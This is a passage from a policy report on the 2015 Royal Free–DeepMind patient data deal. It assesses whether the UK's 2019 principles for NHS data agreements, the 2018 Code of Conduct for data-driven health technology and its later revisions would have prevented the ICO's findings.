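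O'Shaughnessy answered that the two words differed very little. He said that, as with oil, buyers would walk away if the NHS charged too much, leaving "nothing to share" (Hansard). But Mitchell wanted the NHS to get as much as possible from each contract, whereas O'Shaughnessy wanted the greatest total benefit to health and the economy, with fair recognition of what the NHS had put in. A trust that accepts a useful app but no money might do well by O'Shaughnessy's standard and badly by Mitchell's.

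The minister did move closer to Mitchell's position on one point. He praised Sensyne Health, a medical AI company founded by another peer, Lord Drayson, for giving hospital trusts shares in the company and royalties on algorithms built from their data. He said this treated data as "a form of capital invested" and not just a service rendered. Mitchell had declared at the start of his speech that he held shares in Sensyne.

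Under O'Shaughnessy's distinction, the Trust mostly provided DeepMind with a service by testing an app, while Moorfields was closer to an investor because its scans were used to develop the product. Shares would also have been risky for either hospital, because their value depends on how one company performs.

### The 2019 principles and the 2015 deal

The government's answer was a set of guiding principles, first drafted in December 2018 and revised the following July in *Creating the right framework to realise the benefits for patients* (2019). They apply to data agreements that any NHS organisation makes with a commercial partner, and to others whose results could be commercialised. In outline, the five principles are:

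1. The use of the data must have an explicit aim of improving patients' health or care, or the running of the NHS, with measurable benefits where possible.
2. NHS organisations should agree fair terms for themselves and for the NHS as a whole, and their boards are ultimately responsible for this.
3. No agreement should give a partner exclusive use of raw data or stop the NHS from maximising the value of its data nationally.
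4. Agreements should be transparent and clearly communicated.
5. Agreements should comply with all the law on privacy, confidentiality and security.

The third principle kept Mitchell's word "maximise", but the standard for the terms a hospital negotiates is "fair". The principles cover identifiable records as well as anonymised ones, so a trust could not avoid them by arguing, as the Royal Free did, that it was sharing data for direct care.

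The 2015 deal would have failed the fifth principle, given the ICO's ruling, and the fourth, because patients did not know about the transfer. It would probably have passed the first, because faster treatment of kidney injury plainly benefits patients, although the Trust did not publish its estimate of the hours saved until a year after the records were transferred. On the third principle, neither the Committee nor Mitchell suggested that DeepMind had exclusive rights, and by June 2017 DeepMind had signed a similar deal with a hospital trust in Somerset.

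The second principle, on price, is the hardest to apply. A board would need to know what Streams would otherwise have cost, what the testing was worth to DeepMind and whether the Trust had any claim on later sales. *Creating the right framework* contained no method for working this out.

Outsiders could not easily do this calculation either, because the 2016 contract was public only in redacted form. When the National Data Guardian (2017) answered a freedom of information request about the deal, the Trust redacted a summary of the main terms to protect commercial interests. Under the fourth principle, a trust should be open about its agreements, but it is unclear whether that includes the figures needed to judge if the agreements are fair.

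The government planned to fill the gap with a National Centre of Expertise. It would sit in NHSX, a new unit in charge of NHS digital policy, and start work in 2019 if possible. Its staff would help trusts to negotiate, draft standard contracts, and develop benchmarks for good agreements. This was a more modest version of the negotiating team Mitchell had wanted, without the fund. It could have helped the Royal Free in 2015, though perhaps more with the contract than the price, since the ICO had criticised the agreement's loose terms.

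### Charging for access in 2025 and 2026

The argument has since moved to national schemes, such as the Health Data Research Service, which is to give researchers access to NHS data, and the Federated Data Platform, software that the American company Palantir runs for NHS England. *Trust and trade* (Sagkriotis, 2026), a policy paper on how patients see the commercial use of their data, discusses the case alongside this platform and the debate over what a national data service should charge.

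Sagkriotis, a consultant on health data, distinguishes three ways of making money from records: selling access to them, using them to develop a product, and charging a fee that only covers the cost of providing access. A fee that only covers costs avoids the valuation problem that the Committee's witnesses could not solve, because the NHS needs to know only its own costs. It may also look less like a sale. But it would not satisfy Mitchell or Bell, since a company that built a profitable algorithm would pay no more than one that built nothing. Any fee would also be the kind of barrier to entry that Harvey opposed.

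The NHS pays the supplier of the Federated Data Platform, so the question of whether it charges enough for its data hardly arises. Sagkriotis reports warnings in medical journals that patients may lose trust if they think companies are profiting from NHS data and cannot see a public benefit. Perrin described the same concern to the Committee, and a higher price for access would not remove it.

Sagkriotis uses the case to show what happens when an organisation completes the legal process before talking to patients. Sagkriotis describes the sharing as having had "legal authorisation", but also reports the ICO's finding that the Trust had broken the law. The mistake makes the case look like a lawful deal that patients found unfair, which would fit the paper's focus on profit better than the actual case does.

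One of the paper's five proposed safeguards, a public register of data agreements, would have made a real difference to the debate about price. The register would list who obtained access, for what purpose and what they gave in exchange. If the Trust had been obliged to register the 2015 deal, patients could have learned of it without waiting for a journalist to report it, and people arguing over whether the data was free would have had some figures to use. However, Sagkriotis does not intend the safeguards to cover the use of data in clinical care. The Trust had always maintained that Streams was direct care, so by its own account it would not have had to register the deal.

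## Would the 2018 code of conduct have prevented the case?

The code of conduct for data-driven health and care technology (the Code) would probably not have prevented the case on its own. The Department of Health and Social Care published it on 5 September 2018, fourteen months after the ICO ruled against the Trust. If DeepMind and the Trust had followed such a code in 2015, they would have assessed the privacy risks before moving any records, justified the number of records and written a tighter contract. But the Code was voluntary, and its ten principles did not settle whether testing an app counts as direct care, the question on which the Trust's legal position depended.

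### What the Code contained

Lord O'Shaughnessy, the health minister, launched the Code at an NHS conference and called its principles "the rules of engagement" between industry and the health system. According to the government's announcement, *New guidance to help NHS patients benefit from digital technology* (2018), the Code's aims were to get the NHS and taxpayers a good deal, set clear guidelines on protecting patient data, steer suppliers towards products that suit the NHS, and bring in the best technology faster.

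The law firm Covington listed the principles on LexBlog, a site that carries lawyers' blogs. In outline, a supplier should:

1. define who will use the product;
2. define the value it adds;
3. be fair, transparent and accountable about the data it uses;
4. use only data in proportion to what the user needs;
5. use open technical standards;
6. be open about the limits of the data and algorithms;
7. build in security from the design stage;
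8. define the commercial strategy;
9. show evidence that the product works for its intended use;
10. state the type of algorithm, the reasons for choosing it, and how the supplier will monitor and validate it.

The department made five commitments of its own. It would simplify regulation and funding, make room for experiments, encourage the NHS to adopt new products, help NHS systems work together, and listen to users. It also planned a quality mark to help NHS buyers find businesses that followed the Code, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Code on data-driven health technologies developed in the UK*.

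Companies could sign up immediately but did not have to. The department asked for comments and expected to issue a final version in December. It planned to decide how to enforce the Code after that, according to *UK Government publishes draft Code of Conduct* (2018), a briefing by another law firm, Simmons & Simmons.

### Who connected the Code with the case

Neither the ten principles nor the government's announcement names DeepMind or the Royal Free. The long extracts from the Code that Pinsent Masons quoted don't mention them either.

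Ministers had come close to making the link in June 2018, in their reply to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. They accepted that the case held lessons for data-driven technology, and in a separate answer promised to work with the ICO and the National Data Guardian on "codes of conduct and guidance" (Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy). On 5 July, the Bishop of Oxford asked about the ethical release of data for research. In reply, O'Shaughnessy promised a code by the end of the year on the proper use of AI in the NHS, but did not mention the case (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford asks Government about use and handling of NHS data*, 2018).

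The trade press linked the codes to the case more directly. When an NHS England official also promised a code that month, Digital Health's *NHS England 'to publish AI code of conduct later this year'* (2018) gave the ICO's investigation as an example of the data protection problems that had "marred" the use of AI, although Streams used no AI. Digital Health mentioned the ruling again in September in its report on the launch, *Government publishes code of conduct for AI and data-driven healthcare tech* (2018).

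A briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing, *New government code of conduct for data driven technologies* (2018), made the strongest claim for the Code. Citing the case as an example, it argued that applying the Code's principles to future partnerships "would go some way to preventing failures such as this". It attributed the failure to a template NHS contract that nobody had adapted to DeepMind's work. That explanation is too narrow. The ICO criticised the contract, but it also found two problems that better drafting would not have fixed: the Trust had no valid basis for sharing the records and had not properly informed patients.

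In the House of Lords the day after the launch, Lord Freyberg cited the Royal Free as an example of the "barter deals" by which valuable data was leaking out of the NHS (Parallel Parliament (2018)). O'Shaughnessy replied that the Code set out what the government expected "on data governance and commercial agreements", again without naming the case (Hansard). He applied it to DeepMind only in December, after a peer asked what would happen to patient data when Google absorbed the company's health business. His written answer, in Parallel Parliament's *DeepMind* (2018), cited the Code as the principles "we expect NHS trusts and industry partners to follow". He was referring to DeepMind's future conduct and did not say what the Code would have done in 2015.

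### Applying the Code to the 2015 arrangement

No regulator or court has assessed the 2015 arrangement against the Code, so the comparison below is this report's own analysis. It covers what each relevant principle would have required and whether that would have dealt with a fault the ICO found.

*Unleashing the potential of data-driven health and care*, by the lawyers Hale and Drabu (2018), gives the fullest account of the principle of openness about data. A supplier should draw up a data flow map, which records what personal data it uses, how, on what legal basis and with what safeguards. It should also carry out an impact assessment to find the privacy risks. Simmons & Simmons add that the parties should consult the ICO where necessary and use the results when writing the data-sharing agreement.

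The principle's main strength is that it puts the assessment before the transfer, since the Trust transferred the data without first finishing an assessment or consulting the ICO. An earlier assessment would have shown that a company was about to receive the records of people who knew nothing about the transfer.

The data flow map would have been less help. The Trust believed the legal basis was "direct care" and would have entered that, so the map would have recorded the error without correcting it. A year after the Code, *Artificial Intelligence* (Joshi and Morley, 2019), a report edited for the NHS digital policy unit NHSX, included clear advice that developing software with medical data "should always be considered as a secondary use", even if the software will eventually serve direct care. The same passage classes such work as research that needs approval from the Health Research Authority.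 If the Trust had followed that advice in 2015, it could not have relied on implied consent.

The Code's principle of proportionate data matches the ICO's finding on excessive data almost exactly. Under the Code, a supplier must be able to explain to the public why it needed the data and how the data meets a user's need. DeepMind would have had to explain why testing the app needed 1.6 million records.

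But the Code set no threshold for how many records were too many. It pointed suppliers to the national data opt-out, which since May 2018 had let patients refuse the use of their records for anything other than direct care. If the Trust had gone on calling the test direct care, it would have had no reason to leave out patients who had opted out.

**Type of algorithm.** DeepMind could have met this principle easily. The Code asked suppliers to be open about the "learning methodology (if any)" of an algorithm, wording that also covers a fixed set of rules like the one in Streams. The ICO found no fault with the algorithm, so the principle would not have changed its ruling. But a plain public statement that Streams applied an NHS decision tree would have prevented years of confusion about whether DeepMind was training AI on the records. It might also have led someone at the Trust to ask why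 the 2015 contract allowed much broader analytics.

The Code's principle on evidence of effectiveness called for more evidence for products that could do more harm, though the department and its partners were still working out the levels required when the Code appeared. The ICO did not rule on whether Streams worked. The Trust maintained that it was checking the app's safety, so it could have cited this principle to argue for testing on real records, but the principle would not have made that testing lawful.

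Under the Code, the parties were to consider the commercial terms before involving lawyers, including the project's scope, length and value, who would own the intellectual property and who would bear liability. The Code also advised them to get legal advice and leave enough time to prepare the contract.

Scope is the issue most relevant to the ICO's findings. A contract limited to testing one kidney alert would have largely answered the criticism that the 2015 terms were too loose. Settling liability would have helped less, because a hospital keeps its legal duties as data controller no matter who agrees to pay for mistakes.

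The Code's provisions on value would probably have allowed the deal. Its suggested ways of sharing value included royalties, shares in the company, better datasets and reduced prices for the product. Five years' free use of Streams is a generous price reduction. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Digital innovation in the NHS* (2018), quotes the Code's aim that the NHS's contribution should be "fully recognised and compensated", but Freshfields' *Sharing is caring* notes that the Code did not prescribe what a fair share would be. Critics who thought the Trust had given its data away therefore could not have used the Code to prove it.

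### Would anyone have had to follow it?

The code's ten principles applied mainly to suppliers, whereas the ICO ruled against the hospital trust. Even if DeepMind had met all of them, the Trust would still have needed its own legal basis for releasing the records.

The journalist Postelnicu reported in *Breaking down the UK's code of conduct for data-driven healthcare technology* that the department also wanted people who commission and buy technology to look for the principles in suppliers. Hale and Drabu thought the commercial principle was mainly for NHS buyers, who should know what they want from a technology before they talk to companies. A well-briefed Trust could therefore have used the Code as a list of questions for DeepMind. The Code offered less guidance on the Trust's own duty of confidence to patients.

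The Code carried no penalty for suppliers that ignored it. In an NHSX survey in May and June 2019, almost a third of developers said they were not working in line with the Code or were not sure, most commonly because they did not know it existed. Most respondents were also unaware of the commercial arrangement through which they had obtained their data (Joshi and Morley). Such ignorance is less likely at a company as prominent as DeepMind, but developers' unfamiliarity with their own commercial arrangements suggests that the Code's principle on commercial strategy had made little difference to ordinary practice.

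Existing law also required much of what was in the Code. Osborne Clarke observed that the principles mirrored duties under the General Data Protection Regulation, and Joshi and Morley wrote that most of them reflected existing law or NHS guidance. They counted only the three on algorithms, evidence and commercial strategy as entirely new. The ICO based its ruling on duties that the Data Protection Act 1998 already imposed on the Trust in 2015. A hospital that had misread a binding law seems unlikely to have done better with a voluntary code that repeated it.

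The best argument that the Code would have helped is that the Trust thought it was complying with the law. A single document that brings scattered duties together and sets out what to do first may help people who make that kind of mistake. Hale and Drabu, who advised on such projects, wrote that NHS buyers often failed to consider or document basic issues like those in the Code before they introduced a technology. Data protection law also gave hospitals little help in judging whether they were getting a fair price, so the Code's commercial principle filled a gap, even without a formula.

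A Trust and a company that took the Code seriously would probably have transferred fewer records, at a later date and under a better contract, but they could still have transferred them without a legal basis.

### Was it the framework the Committee wanted?

The government's announcement of the Code does not mention the national framework that the Committee requested in April 2018, and the Code differs from that framework in most respects.

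| | The Committee's framework | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Author | NHS England and the National Data Guardian, with help from the ICO, Caldicott Guardians and experienced trusts | Department of Health and Social Care, with an open invitation to comment |
| Audience | NHS organisations that share data | Mainly suppliers, and also NHS buyers |
| Contents | Sharing anonymised data, its value, access for small companies, telling patients and letting them opt out | The whole product, including its data, security, algorithm, evidence and commercial terms |
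| Deadline | End of 2018 | First version in September 2018; revised version in February 2019 |

The Code was closer to the facts of the case in one way, because it covered identifiable records as well as anonymised ones. But the Committee had wanted the National Data Guardian, Dame Fiona Caldicott, to help write it. She had already explained to the Trust why developing technology is not direct care, and a framework from her office might have given every hospital that explanation.

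The Code also left the guidance on commercial strategy unfinished. The day after the launch, O'Shaughnessy told peers that his department would spend the autumn on further guidelines, which became the government's five principles for NHS data agreements.

### Reactions and the revision of February 2019

One reader of Digital Health saw no mention of patient consent in the consultation, and another called the Code "a collection of vague platitudes". Consent is the weakest point in the comparison with 2015, because the case began with a hospital that assumed it had its patients' consent.

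Duxbury's *Bringing the public along on the health tech revolution* was more favourable to the Code. She wrote it for Ipsos, a research company that had run discussions with patients and the public for DeepMind. Those discussions produced six principles for partnerships between the NHS and technology companies, including transparency, data security and measurable benefits to care, and she found that they overlapped heavily with the Code's ten. Her employer's work for DeepMind is a reason to read her welcome with some care.

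Duxbury warned that if a hospital simply announces a partnership with a technology company, people who know little about the background may opt out on principle. Participants often asked why the NHS needed outside technology companies at all, and some had not known that private firms help to deliver NHS care. If the Trust had been open in 2015, it might therefore have lost some patients' cooperation. But patients were entitled to make that choice, and the Trust denied it to them by keeping quiet.

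The department released a revised Code on 19 February 2019, according to Digital Health's *Ten principles of NHS AI code of conduct published* (2019). The department had consulted industry, academics, regulators and patient groups (Pinsent Masons). The revised Code still had ten principles, but they were reordered and partly reworded. The principle on proportionate data became one about using data in line with the guidelines for its purpose. The principle on algorithms now included an ethical examination of how the supplier uses data, and the one on evidence now covered value for money.

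The emphasis on purpose fits the case better than the original wording, because the dispute was over what the Trust was using the records for. NHSX later began work with University College London on an online version of the Code, in which developers would answer questions about each new product, including whether they used data only for the purpose it was gathered for (Joshi and Morley). DeepMind would have found this hard to answer honestly in 2015, because the Trust had collected the records to treat patients and was about to use them to test an app.

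According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Government 'Code of Conduct for data-driven health and care technology'* (2019), the revised Code also drew on ethical principles that the Council, an independent advisory body, had set out in 2015, including respect for persons and public participation. In the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Response to code of conduct for data driven health and care technology*, Carol Dezateux, who chaired an Academy project on data-driven technology, acknowledged that the Code began with understanding users' needs, but argued that patients and the public must be "active and meaningful partners" in developing the technology. The users of an app like Streams are clinicians, so a company can study their needs closely without ever speaking to the patients whose records it holds, which is roughly what DeepMind admitted it had done.

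Joshi and Morley, who worked on the revision, wrote in a 2019 blog post, *Ethics is our competitive advantage*, that the government still had to get much clearer about what good practice looks like for algorithms and for commercial strategy.

### The 2021 guide

In January 2021 the department replaced the Code with *A guide to good practice for digital and data-driven health technologies*. Covington's *UK's Department of Health and Social Care publishes updated guidance* (2021) dates it to 6 January, while another law firm's summary, Addleshaw Goddard's *Good practice for digital health technologies*, gives 19 January. The AI Lab at NHSX led the work on the guide (Digital Health).

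The guide has twelve principles and, like the Code, sets out for suppliers what the NHS looks for when it buys technology. The change of title from "code of conduct" to "guide" hardly suggests tougher enforcement. But suppliers that build in the principles early should find it easier to sell to the NHS, because they will already meet many of its criteria.

Official bodies still refer to the guide. NICE, which assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS, links its evidence standards for digital products to the guide's eleventh principle, on showing that a product brings clinical, social, economic or behavioural benefits. The NHS website on digital regulations also refers to a government guide to good practice in its advice for organisations deciding whether AI is right for a problem, which is the position the Trust was in when DeepMind offered it an app.
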